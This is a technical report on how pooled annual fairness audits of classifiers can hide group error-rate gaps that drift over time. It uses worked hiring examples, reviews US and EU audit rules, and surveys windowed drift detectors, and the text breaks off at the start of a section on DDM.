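# Static audits and windowed monitoring of classifiers whose error rates drift by group

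## What static audits and windowed monitors measure

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. Banks use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to predict which patients will get worse, and employers to choose applicants to interview. A classifier with few errors overall may still make most of them on one group of people, so auditors compare error rates between groups. Many do this only once, in a static audit, which produces a single result from data collected before launch or pooled over a whole period of use, often a year. Windowed monitoring repeats the same measurement over successive or sliding stretches of recent cases, called windows, whose length is set in days or number of cases. The two methods can disagree about the same classifier in the same year because the people it sorts and their circumstances change while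 the program stays the same.

### Error rates, gaps and tolerance

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool on 5,000 job applicants in a year, and a panel later establishes whether each applicant, including those the tool rejected, was qualified. Employers almost never have such a panel, which is a serious difficulty in practice. "Qualified" is the positive class. Each applicant belongs to one of two groups, A or B.

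| | Group A | Group B | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| of whom the tool rejects | 80 | 36 | 116 |
| Unqualified applicants | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| of whom the tool passes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 18% | 11.6% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The false-negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks negative, which here means the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it marks positive. A gap is the difference between two groups in the same error rate, in percentage points. Subtracting group A's rate from group B's gives a gap of +8 points in false-negative rates and zero in false-positive rates. If the tool later came to reject a larger share of group A's qualified applicants than of group B's, the false-negative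 gap would turn negative. An analyst who recorded only the absolute gap would not see that group A now had the higher rate.

An audit also needs a tolerance, the largest gap it accepts. The tool in the table passes with a tolerance of 10 points but fails with one of 5. Somebody has to choose this number, because it cannot be derived from statistics. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the usual procedure, in which a practitioner picks a metric, computes it as a single value over a test set, and compares that value with a fixed threshold. Ferrara's example is the four-fifths rule of US employment practice, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Ferrara objects that this procedure treats a noisy estimate as exact and so produces false alarms for small groups.

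The choice of metric matters at least as much as the threshold. A selection rate is the share of a group that the tool passes, qualified or not. Equal selection rates across groups go by the name of statistical parity, while equalized odds, another common standard, requires equal false-negative and equal false-positive rates. The two standards can give different answers on the same data. If p is the share of a group that is truly positive, then

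selection rate = p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

In both groups of the table, p is 20%. Group A's selection rate is therefore 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%, and group B's is 20.4%. The false-negative rates differ by 8 points but the selection rates differ by only 1.6, because four applicants in five are unqualified and the tool makes the same errors about them in both groups. If the qualified share of group B rose from 20% to about 22%, the selection rates would be equal, but the tool would still reject 18% of that group's qualified members, against 10% of group A's. An audit of selection rates can therefore miss a gap in error rates even when those rates don't change over time.

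### Averaging over people and averaging over time

The last column of the table averages over people, so each group's rate is weighted by its share of the qualified applicants. The overall false-negative rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 18% = 11.6%, which is close to group A's rate because group A makes up four fifths of these applicants. Someone who saw only the 11.6% couldn't tell that the groups differ.

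The columns for group A and group B contain an average as well, though it is easier to overlook. Each covers a whole year. If a quarter of group B's qualified applicants apply in the spring, then spring contributes a quarter of the weight to that group's yearly rate, and in general

a group's rate for the period = the sum over windows of (the share of its true positives that fall in the window) × (its rate in the window).

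The 18% average could come from a rate of 18% in every month, or from 10% until August and a far higher rate afterwards. An analyst computes the pooled gap once, as the difference between two such averages over all cases in the period. If one group fares better in spring and the other in autumn, those differences can largely cancel out in the pooled gap.

An error rate may average over people, over time, or over both. A static audit that reports one rate for everyone for the whole year averages over both. Fairness audits usually report a yearly rate for each group, which still averages over time. A single monthly rate for all users shows changes from month to month but combines the groups. Many engineers monitor errors this way with a drift detector, a rule that reads a stream of results and raises an alarm when their distribution appears to have changed. The stream usually contains the classifier's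 errors on all cases, without separating them by group.

Splitting the data by both group and month can leave too few cases to measure a small group's error rate reliably. Group B has 200 qualified applicants in the year, or about 17 a month. At a false-negative rate of 18%, the tool rejects about three of those 17. One rejection more or fewer moves the monthly rate by 6 points, which is most of the gap the auditor was looking for. Auditors pool the months to get enough cases, but then they can't tell when the group's error rate changed.

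An audit before launch is also limited because its data come from an earlier period or a purpose-built test set, not from the tool's actual use. It can establish that the gap was within tolerance on those data, but any claim about next year depends on next year's cases resembling them.

### How an error rate can drift while the classifier stays the same

Let x be the inputs of a case (in the example, the contents of the résumé) and y the correct answer. Concept drift is a change over time in P(y | x), the probability that a case with inputs x is truly positive. Suppose that people without a degree begin to learn a trade in other ways and do the work well. A résumé that indicated an unqualified applicant five years ago now indicates a qualified one. The classifier learned the old relation between x and y, so it still rejects that résumé.

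The inputs can change without any such drift. If the employer advertises in a new city, résumés of a kind that used to be rare may become common, though each kind is still as likely as before to come from a qualified applicant. Only P(x), the mix of inputs, changes. The outcome can also become more or less common. If a competitor closes and its experienced staff start looking for work, P(y), the share of applicants who are qualified, may double, while qualified applicants look the same on paper as before. By Bayes' rule, a change in P(y) also changes the probability that any given résumé belongs to a qualified person, so some writers count it as a form of concept drift. This report names it separately because it affects the error rates differently.

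A false-negative rate covers only truly positive cases, so for a fixed classifier it depends only on what those cases look like. If the outcome becomes more common but positive and negative cases each look the same as before, the false-negative and false-positive rates stay the same while the selection rate changes. For example, if the qualified share of group A doubled from 20% to 40%, the tool would pass 39% of the group instead of 22%, with the same error rates. A monitor that tracks selection rates would report a large change, but one that tracks error rates would report none.

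A change in the inputs, by contrast, can raise the false-negative rate without any concept drift. If the tool has always been poor at reading résumés from the new city, the rate rises when those résumés make up a larger share of the qualified applicants. So a rising false-negative rate is evidence that something has changed among the positive cases, but it doesn't show whether the meaning of the inputs changed or only their mix. An engineer needs to know which changed to decide how to retrain the model, but the distinction matters less to an auditor who asks whether qualified people in one group now face more rejections than those in another.

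Drift can also be classified as sudden, gradual or recurring. Each kind can affect a single group, even when the classifier has no access to group membership, if the inputs whose meaning changes are more common in that group. Sudden drift happens from one week to the next. For example, if a licensing board replaces a certificate that mostly members of group B hold, the tool, which gives credit for the old certificate, starts to reject people who hold the new one. Gradual drift might occur as informal training spreads through group B over two or three years, so that a missing degree slowly stops being a bad sign for its members but remains one for group A. Recurring drift can follow the seasons. If many of group B's applicants do seasonal work, a break in employment may be uninformative for those who apply in the autumn but a valid warning sign for those who apply in the spring, so the tool's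 errors rise and fall over the year. Pooling a year of data averages over one complete cycle of this pattern, so a year is about the worst window length for detecting it.

The gap between groups changes only if drift affects them unequally. If error rates rise by 5 points in both groups, the classifier gets worse but the gap stays the same. Unequal drift may also narrow a gap. Fairness drift is a change after deployment in the gap between groups, whether or not the model has changed. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, credits the term to 2025 work by Davis and colleagues and applies it to property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where assessed values stayed fixed between updates while house prices rose at different rates in different neighbourhoods. Models can remain in use unchanged for many years. Liu notes that US mortgage lenders had to use credit-score models from the early 2000s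 until replacements were approved in 2022.

### What existing rules require

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the most explicit audit rule. It prohibits screening candidates for a job or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

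The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies what the auditor must calculate. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most-selected category to get the impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. None of these calculations uses the correct answer, so the required minimum includes no false-negative or false-positive rate. The screening tool in the table above would have an impact ratio of 0.93 (20.4 divided by 22), which is above four fifths despite the tool's 8-point gap.

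The rule lets an audit pool historical data, meaning data from actual use of the tool, across employers and across years. An employer may rely on an audit that uses several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In the rule's example, an employer with three years of data may base its next audit on all three. Since an employer may rely on an audit for a year, the oldest cases behind a valid audit could be four years old by the end. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't specify which historical data an audit must use, but an audit that limits the data to a certain period should explain why. Using a long pool instead of a short, recent window therefore avoids the need for a justification. The example tables in the Rules of the City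 of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* have no column for dates, and the section doesn't require auditors to add one.

The same worked tables show a reason for this leniency. They divide 2,571 applicants into 14 combinations of sex, race and ethnicity. The lowest impact ratio, 0.789, belongs to a category of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Dividing such a category by month would leave one or two people in each month. Under the rule, an auditor may exclude any category with less than 2% of the data from the ratios, and an employer may use test data if there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has set no specific requirement for statistical significance. In one of the department's examples, six months of an employment agency's own data are not enough.

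Local Law 144 also sets no tolerance. The department states in its answers that the law requires no specific action on the results of an audit, although other anti-discrimination laws may. Compliance with even the annual audit is uncertain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate.

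By Liu's summary, Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the act's requirements. A change in a classifier's error rates does not trigger a new assessment if nobody has modified the classifier. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting performance data throughout the system's lifetime, but Liu points out that it does not specify what should trigger a review. It also does not specify an error rate to compute for each group or a window to compute it over, so a provider could build a good windowed monitor under Article 72 but is not required to.

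Colorado no longer plans to require periodic measurement. Its 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required an impact assessment when an organisation deployed a high-risk system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. This combined New York's annual schedule with the European focus on changes to the system. The act never came into force. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists the impact assessments among the duties that the legislature dropped, along with the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

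According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations that use a covered system must notify consumers, describe the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, correct wrong personal data and offer human review on request. The summary mentions no recurring measurement that could be split by date. These remedies are for individuals, so a rejected applicant can ask for a review of one decision but cannot learn from it whether rejections of qualified people in the same group had doubled since June.

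Parts of the new act could still help an auditor. Developers must tell their customers about material updates, and both sides must keep records for at least three years. The Senate's version of 6 May, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), includes version identifiers and changelogs in those records. It also requires developers to supply instructions for "monitoring" where applicable, but doesn't define what a user should monitor. Such records would date every change in the software but not changes in the applicants. The details were still unsettled in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) responds to a draft of 6 October and complains that final rules will arrive only shortly before they take effect.

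Courts have sometimes gone further than legislatures. Liu cites a 2022 settlement between the United States and Meta under which the company reported to an independent reviewer every four months against numerical targets, with court oversight until June 2026. This is windowed measurement with a fairly long window. A 2024 settlement with SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, follows the static model, requiring a third party to validate any new screening score before the company uses it. Liu objects that none of these arrangements times audits by movements in the market that the algorithm prices, as Liu would prefer. This is practicable for house prices, because sales are public and frequent. An equivalent signal is harder to identify for a hiring tool, where the change that matters may show up first in the tool's errors.

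### The question in exact form

A period of use is divided into windows numbered 1 to T. The true gap in window t, g(t), is group B's false-negative rate minus group A's, as measured with an unlimited supply of cases. An audit of the pooled data computes a single gap G for the whole period and passes the classifier when |G| ≤ τ, where τ is the tolerance. The first question is whether the classifier can pass while |g(t)| > τ in some or even most of the windows. If it can, the second question is whether a monitor that had only the cases up to each moment, and could only estimate g(t), would have raised an alarm. The answer has to include the detection delay, measured in time or number of cases from the real change to the alarm, and how often the same monitor would have raised an alarm in a year when the true gap stayed within the tolerance.

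## How a whole-period average can hide a gap between groups

A classifier can pass a pooled audit even when the gap between groups exceeds the tolerance in several windows, or in every one. This would happen even with unlimited data, so sampling noise is not the cause. The examples below use true rates, without sampling error, except where a confidence interval appears.

### The pooled gap as a difference between two averages

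Let w_A(t) be the share of group A's true positives that fall in window t, and r_A(t) group A's false-negative rate in that window. Let w_B(t) and r_B(t) be the same quantities for group B. Each group's shares add up to 1. The pooled gap is

G = Σ w_B(t) r_B(t) − Σ w_A(t) r_A(t),

where Σ means a sum over all windows. The two averages use different weights if the groups' qualified applicants come at different times of year.

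Adding and subtracting Σ w_B(t) r_A(t) turns the formula into

G = Σ w_B(t) g(t) + Σ [w_B(t) − w_A(t)] r_A(t).

The first sum is an average of the window gaps g(t), weighted by the share of group B's cases that arrive in each window. The second sum contains no gaps, and it is zero if the two groups' cases arrive in the same proportions over the year or if group A's error rate never changes. Demographers have long used this kind of split. One example is Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 method, which divides the difference between two populations' overall rates into a part due to their subgroup rates and a part due to their make-up (Keiding and Clayton, 2014, *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*).

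When the second sum is zero, the pooled gap is a plain average of the window gaps. It can be small even if some window gaps are large, either because the large ones are rare (dilution) or because they have opposite signs (cancellation). When the second sum is not zero, the pooled gap can be zero even if every window has the same nonzero gap (shifting mix).

### Dilution

Suppose group A's error rate is constant and the gap is zero except during one stretch, when it is d. If a fraction f of group B's true positives fall in that stretch, the pooled gap is f × d. An audit with tolerance τ therefore passes any gap up to τ/f. With a tolerance of 5 points, it passes a gap of up to 10 points for half the year, 20 points for a quarter, or 60 points for a single month.

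Take an employer with more applicants than the one in the earlier example. Each month, 450 qualified members of group A and 50 of group B apply. The screening tool rejects 20% of these applicants in each group through September. From October, the rate for group B rises to 35%.

| | January–September | October–December | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified applicants | 4,050 | 1,350 | 5,400 |
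| Group A, false-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, qualified applicants | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Group B, false-negative rate | 20% | 35% | 23.75% |
| Gap | 0 | +15 | +3.75 |
| Everybody, false-negative rate | 20% | 21.5% | 20.4% |

The pooled gap is 3.75 points, a quarter of 15, and falls within a 5-point tolerance. The rate for all applicants also gives little sign of the problem, since it rises by only 1.5 points in the last quarter. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, give a similar example from census data. They altered the incomes of women under 36 in private employment, about 10% of the people in the data, and an income classifier's accuracy fell sharply for these women but barely changed overall. In their wider experiments on the same data, two standard drift detectors that tracked overall accuracy, ADWIN and DDM, missed 45% and 25%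 of the artificial changes, respectively. Most of the missed changes were in subgroups smaller than a tenth of the population. The detectors were nearly always right for larger subgroups, because the changes then affected a large share of all cases.

The fraction f is a share of cases, not days. If only 10% of group B's qualified applicants applied between October and December, the same 15-point gap would add 1.5 points to the pooled figure instead of 3.75. The smaller number might be a fair measure of the year's total harm, but it would be an even worse measure of how the tool treats people who apply in those months.

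An existing gap changes how much an audit can miss. If group B's rate had been 3 points above group A's to the end of September, the tool would have failed the audit once the last-quarter gap exceeded 11 points. If group B's rate had been 3 points below, the last-quarter gap could have reached 29 points without failing. An audit can therefore miss a larger late gap against a group that the tool used to favour slightly.

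Repeating the calculation doesn't help much if the auditor keeps adding new data to old. If the number of applicants is steady, the pooled gap after h months without a gap and m months with a gap d is d × m/(h + m). An auditor who recomputed the employer's figure every month from January would first see it exceed 5 points the following February, in the fifth month of the drift. If the drift instead followed three years of pooled data without a gap, a length that New York's rule for hiring tools permits, the figure would take 19 months to exceed 5 points. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, state the general limit that the t-th case can move a running average by at most 1/t. Group B's 600th qualified applicant can therefore change the group's pooled rate by no more than 0.17 points, and the 1,800th by no more than 0.06.

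### Cancellation

Dilution can hide only a gap below τ/f, but cancellation has no such limit. Suppose the tool rejects 20% of group A's qualified applicants all year, but 26% of group B's from January to June and 14% from July to December. The gap is +6 points in the first half and −6 in the second. If group B's qualified applicants are split evenly between the two halves, both groups have a pooled rate of 20%. The audit would pass even with a tolerance of zero, and it would also pass if the gaps were +15 and −15 points.

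Whether that year's results are a problem depends on what the auditor wants to protect. Group B lost nothing as a group, since the tool rejected 120 of its 600 qualified applicants, the same number as at a steady 20%. But the 18 additional people it rejected in the first half were different people from the 18 it spared in the second. Group A's members also did worse than group B's from July onwards. An auditor who cares about equal treatment at the time of application would count both halves of the year as failures. Seasonal drift can produce this pattern.

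Employment testing consultants encounter this problem when they combine results from several years. DCI Consulting Group warns that adverse impact, the legal term for a practice that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, may exist in separate years and disappear when an analyst combines their data. Mitratech, which sells compliance software, advises against combining data if a group is favoured in some of it and disfavoured in the rest.

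### Shifting mix

Less obviously, a gap can keep the same size and direction all year and still be zero when the whole year's data are pooled. In the next example, the tool gets worse for everybody in the second half of the year, and most of group B's qualified applicants happen to apply in the first half.

| | First half | Second half | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
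| of whom the tool rejects | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) | 400 (20%) |
| Group B, qualified applicants | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| of whom the tool rejects | 64 (16%) | 36 (36%) | 100 (20%) |
| Gap | +6 | +6 | 0 |

In the split formula, the first sum is +6 and the second is (0.8 − 0.5) × 10 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 30, or −6. The tool had a higher error rate for group B, but this was exactly offset because group B applied mostly in the first half of the year, when error rates were lower. If 90% of group B's cases had fallen in that half, the pooled gap would have been −2, and the audit would have reported a slightly lower error rate for group B than for group A.

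This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) recounts the best-known case. The University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants in autumn 1973, yet women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments shown. Men and women had applied to different departments. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022) describes a case in which combining the data hides a gap. For each user, a system that ranks social media posts places relevant posts from one group of authors below those from another. It also ranks relevant posts lower for casual users than for frequent ones, and the favoured group has a larger share of its relevant posts among casual users, so the other group's disadvantage disappears in the average over all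 users.

Pooling can also create a gap where no window has one. In an example from Mitratech, men and women pass an employment test at equal rates, 50% in 2017 and 20% in 2018. But 400 of the 500 men took the easier 2017 test, compared with 100 of the 200 women, so the combined pass rates are 44% for men and 35% for women. The women's rate is just under 0.80 of the men's, so the test would be suspect under the four-fifths rule.

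Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example of the same effect in *Fairness Shields*. In their example, scaled to periods of 100 people, 99 members of group B and one of group A apply in the first period, and the classifier rejects everybody. In the second, 99 members of group A and one of group B apply, and it accepts everybody. The gap in selection rates is zero in each period but 98 points overall. They prove that if the two groups have equal numbers of cases in every period and each period's gap is within the tolerance, the pooled gap is too. The split formula shows that a slightly weaker condition is enough, because the second sum is zero whenever each window contains the same share of group A's cases as of group B's.

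Another of their results is a check auditors can use whatever the mix. If both groups' rates stay inside one band in every window, and the band is no wider than the tolerance, the pooled gap must also be within the tolerance. With a 5-point tolerance, false-negative rates that stay between 18% and 22% keep the gap within tolerance in each window and over the whole period. Most drift fails the check, including drift that affects both groups equally.

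It is harder to say how often the mix misleads in practice. Cano and colleagues also ran simulations with a "fairness shield", a program that overrides some of a classifier's decisions to keep the gap below a threshold. One version enforced the threshold separately in each of ten periods of 50 people. The condition of equal numbers never held, yet the cumulative gap in selection rates met the threshold in about 96% of the results, and the cumulative gap in true-positive rates met it in all of them. These conditions were favourable, though, because the simulated people came from a fixed distribution and the groups' arrival times therefore differed only by chance. A real employer may recruit from one group mainly in one season.

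Direct standardization corrects for a shifting mix. Keiding and Clayton trace the method to an argument in London in the winter of 1843–44. Edwin Chadwick had compared the health of districts by the average age at which their inhabitants died. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that no two districts had the same distribution of ages, and recalculated each district's figure as if it had the population of the metropolis. An auditor can do the same with windows by choosing one set of weights s(t) for both groups and computing Σ s(t) g(t). In the example of the two half-years, this standardized gap is 6 points whatever the weights.

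Standardization requires dividing the data correctly. Keiding and Clayton describe an 1882 study by the economist Harald Westergaard, covering a period in which 341 Danish doctors died. National death rates by age predicted 301 deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But most doctors lived in towns, where people died younger, and separate predictions for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside added up to 392. Westergaard advised dividing the material until further division no longer changed the result, but an auditor of a small group will run out of cases before that point.

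Standardization also doesn't help with dilution or cancellation, because the standardized gap is still an average over windows. The same limit applies to the Mantel-Haenszel test, which both Mitratech and DCI recommend for several years of data. It compares the groups within each year and then combines the comparisons, so a change in the mix doesn't distort it, but gaps in opposite directions still offset each other. DCI therefore suggests first running a Breslow-Day test, which checks whether the size of the disparity differs between years. If the test finds a difference, the analyst should report the years separately. This order is sensible and would also work for months or quarters, but only if the records have dates. With only a handful of cases, a non-significant Breslow-Day result is weak evidence that the gap was stable.

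### Other summaries of a period

Several other measures could replace the pooled gap. The mean absolute gap is the average of |g(t)| over the windows, the largest window gap is the maximum of |g(t)|, and the latest gap is g(t) in the last window. The table gives these measures for the earlier examples and for a gap that stays at 4 points all year. The windows are months for the drift that began in October and for the constant gap, half-years for the cancelling and shifting-mix examples, and years for Mitratech's test, where the gap is women's pass rate minus men's. The standardized gap gives each window equal weight.

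| | Pooled gap | Standardized gap | Mean absolute gap | Largest window gap | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift from October | +3.75 | +3.75 | 3.75 | 15 | +15 |
| Cancelling half-years | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Shifting mix | 0 | +6 | 6 | 6 | +6 |
| Mitratech's test (pass rates) | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting gap | +4 | +4 | 4 | 4 | +4 |

The mean absolute gap reveals gaps that cancel each other out and is unaffected by the mix, but it dilutes a short-lived gap just as the pooled figure does. Only the largest window gap and the latest gap show the full 15-point gap in the last quarter. All three measures look more reliable in a table of true rates than they would with rates estimated from samples. Taking absolute values stops chance differences from cancelling out, so with 50 qualified applicants a month from group B, a tool with no gap would be expected to show a mean absolute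 gap of nearly 5 points.

These figures measure different things. The pooled gap is how much more often the tool rejected qualified members of group B than of group A over the year. The standardized gap is how much more often it would have done so if both groups had applied at the same times. The mean absolute gap measures how unequal treatment was in a typical month, whichever group was worse off. The largest window gap can be used to check whether the difference was unacceptable in any month. The latest gap matters most to someone about to apply.

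Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner model decisions as tosses of coins whose bias may change from one toss to the next, and distinguish the average of the outcomes, the average of the biases, and the bias of the current coin. A program can compute the average of the outcomes exactly by keeping a running total, with no assumption about how the coins change. The biases are hidden, and nobody can estimate the current one without assuming something about how fast it changes, since a single toss gives almost no information about it. So "the tool rejected 23.75% of group B's qualified applicants last year" can be a plain fact about past decisions, while "the tool now rejects 35% of them" is always an inference. The pooled figure is popular with auditors partly because it is much easier to defend.

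### The case for the pooled figure

The pooled gap also measures total harm, as long as the comparison with group A's pooled rate is fair. Group B had 600 qualified applicants, so a gap of 3.75 points means the tool rejected 22.5 people it would have passed at group A's rate. A lasting gap of 4 points would mean 24 such rejections, slightly more than the October drift caused. But that gap never exceeds a 5-point tolerance in any window, so a monitor that compares each month's gap with the tolerance should never flag it.

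Pooling is also the best way to detect such a gap. One month of this employer's data would be too little to distinguish a 4-point gap from zero. With a year of data, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.4 to 7.6 points, which excludes zero, and with three years it would narrow to about 1.9 to 6.1. An auditor who discarded old cases to stay up to date would lose the only evidence of a small, persistent disadvantage.

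Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021) make the strongest argument for cumulative measurement in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*. They point out that discrimination may add up even when it looks negligible at any one time. They cite evidence that Black and white college graduates in the United States start on similar pay but that their pay diverges over the years. Their learning algorithm, FABBOO, therefore measures the gap from the start of the stream rather than over a recent window. One of its measures, the difference in true-positive rates, equals the false-negative gap used here.

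After each case, FABBOO updates its counts. If the cumulative gap exceeds the tolerance, it calculates how many more members of the disadvantaged group it would have had to accept for the two groups' rates to be equal. For false-negative rates this number is

n = (group B's true positives so far) × (group A's true-positive rate so far) − (group B's true positives accepted so far).

The algorithm then takes the recent members of group B whom it wrongly rejected, ranks them by score, and lowers the group's threshold to the n-th member's score.

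Iosifidis and colleagues compared FABBOO with a variant that monitored only the latest 1,000 cases. Over nine datasets, the cumulative gap in selection rates averaged 0.7 percentage points with FABBOO, 5.2 with the variant, and 19.8 with an older method that corrected the data chunk by chunk. They conclude that short-term corrections do not stop discrimination from accumulating.

The result is weaker evidence against windows than it looks. The FABBOO paper scored every method on the cumulative gap, which FABBOO controls and its rivals don't, and reported no gaps by window. Six of the nine datasets had no usable time order and were shuffled, which removes any drift. The formula for n also lets later decisions make up for earlier ones. In the example of the cancelling half-years, group B has had 300 qualified applicants by the end of June, of whom the tool accepted 222, while group A's true-positive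 rate is 80%. The formula gives n = 300 × 0.8 − 222 = 18. Eighteen extra acceptances between July and December would bring the cumulative gap to zero, so a cumulative target treats the example's pattern of +6 points in one half and −6 in the other as a success.

That may be right where the harm falls on the group as a whole, or repeatedly on the same people, as in the example of pay. It is harder to justify for job applicants who apply once. Even FABBOO uses a sliding window of cases rather than the full history when it changes its threshold, because old cases are a poor guide after drift. In tests with sudden, gradual and recurring drift, Iosifidis and colleagues found that shorter windows gave smaller cumulative gaps but somewhat lower accuracy.

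### Passing, certifying and flagging

Under the simple rule that compares the measured gap with the tolerance, the employer's 3.75 points pass. But an auditor who treats the year's cases as a sample, and wants to know the tool's underlying error rates, has to allow for chance. The standard error of the pooled gap is

√[0.2375 × 0.7625/600 + 0.20 × 0.80/5,400] = 0.018,

or 1.8 points, and the 95% interval is 3.75 ± 3.6, from about 0.2 to 7.3 points. The data are compatible with almost no gap, and also with one well above the tolerance. Group B's 600 cases account for nine tenths of the variance, so more data on group A would hardly help.

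Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, separate two tasks that a simple pass or fail combines: certifying a group and flagging it. To certify a group, the auditor starts by assuming that the disparity is beyond the tolerance and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. To flag a group, the auditor starts by assuming that the disparity is within the tolerance and again needs enough evidence to reject it. A certificate therefore requires the whole interval to lie within the tolerance, and a flag requires the whole interval to lie outside it. The employer's interval contains 5, so the right result is neither a certificate nor a flag. The simple rule passes the tool anyway, which resolves the uncertainty in favor of whoever has the least data.

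Cherian and Candès apply a stricter standard to certificates than to flags, since they consider a false certificate more harmful. When an auditor examines many groups at once, their method limits the probability that any certificate is wrong, but for flags it limits only the expected share that are wrong. In one application, they examined COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 defendants. They flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

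Certificates require a lot of data. In one of their simulations, the procedure certified only 15% of the groups that deserved it with 100 cases, and 71% with 1,600. To certify a measured gap of 3.75 points against a tolerance of 5, the employer would need about eight times as many cases, which is eight years of data at the present rate. Even if the true gap were zero, one year's data would be enough for a certificate only about two-thirds of the time. A rule requiring certificates would therefore fail many small employers whose tools are fair. A tolerance of 5 points may be too strict for a sample of 600 cases.

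In the last quarter alone, the gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 23. That interval is entirely above the tolerance, so it would justify a flag. The last quarter supports a firmer conclusion than the whole period because the other three quarters consist of cases from before the change. An auditor who tests all four quarters needs a somewhat stricter standard than this, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

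This problem remains with larger samples. Cherian and Candès assume that all cases in the audit come from one fixed distribution. If the error rates drift, the closest equivalent is the year's mixture of good and bad months, and a certificate applies to that mixture. An employer with a hundred times as many applicants and the same error rates would get an interval of 3.4 to 4.1 points for the pooled gap. On 31 December, the auditor could correctly certify that this gap was below 5 points, even though the tool had rejected 35% of group B's qualified applicants and 20% of group A's that quarter.

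## How drift detectors decide that an error rate has changed

Drift detectors come from research on data streams, in which cases arrive one at a time and their distribution may change at any moment. Engineers want to know soon after a change that a model has got worse, so they can't wait for a year's data. Their methods solve much of the problem of averaging over time, but in their usual form they still average over people.

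### Scoring each case when its answer arrives

The model predicts from the inputs alone. When the correct answer arrives, the program scores the prediction 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong, and then usually trains the model on the same case. The statistician A. P. Dawid described this approach in 1984 as predictive sequential, or prequential, evaluation. It needs no separate test set, because every case tests the model before the model learns from it. It works equally well for a classifier that has stopped learning, such as the screening tool. To follow the false-negative rate instead of the overall error rate, an analyst scores only the qualified applicants and counts each rejection as 1.

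The simplest summary of the scores e₁, e₂, … is their running average over the whole stream, (e₁ + … + eᵢ)/i. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, object that this average is too pessimistic about a model that is still learning, because it includes the mistakes the model made at the start. After a drift it has the opposite fault. Old cases hold the average down, just as they do when an auditor keeps adding new data to an old pool. The paper recommends two replacements. A sliding window averages only the latest w scores. A fading average keeps every score but multiplies its weight by a factor α, slightly below 1, each time a new case arrives:

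fading average = Σ αⁱ⁻ᵏ eₖ / Σ αⁱ⁻ᵏ.

The weights add up to nearly 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.999 gives an average over roughly the last 1,000 cases. The program stores only two running sums to compute this average, whereas a sliding window requires it to store all w scores.

To measure the benefit, Gama and colleagues simulated streams with one sudden change, using four data generators and two versions of a decision-tree learner. They applied the same drift detector, the Page-Hinkley test described below, to each kind of average. With the whole-stream average, the detector missed the change in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, it raised an alarm about 19,700 cases after the change, compared with about 1,070 for a window of 1,000 cases, 3,130 for a window of 5,000, and 840 for a fading factor of 0.997. The windows and fading averages gave no false alarms and missed the change only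 in a few runs of one combination.

Forgetting faster can cause false alarms, however. In another experiment, the detector monitored the ratio of a short-term average to a long-term one, which cut most delays to a few hundred cases. With windows of 1,000 and 5,000 cases, this version raised false alarms in five of ten runs of one combination.

### DDM

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, compares a model's error rate with its lowest value so far. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, reasoned that the error rate should fall as the model learns from stable data, so a clear rise suggests that the data have changed.

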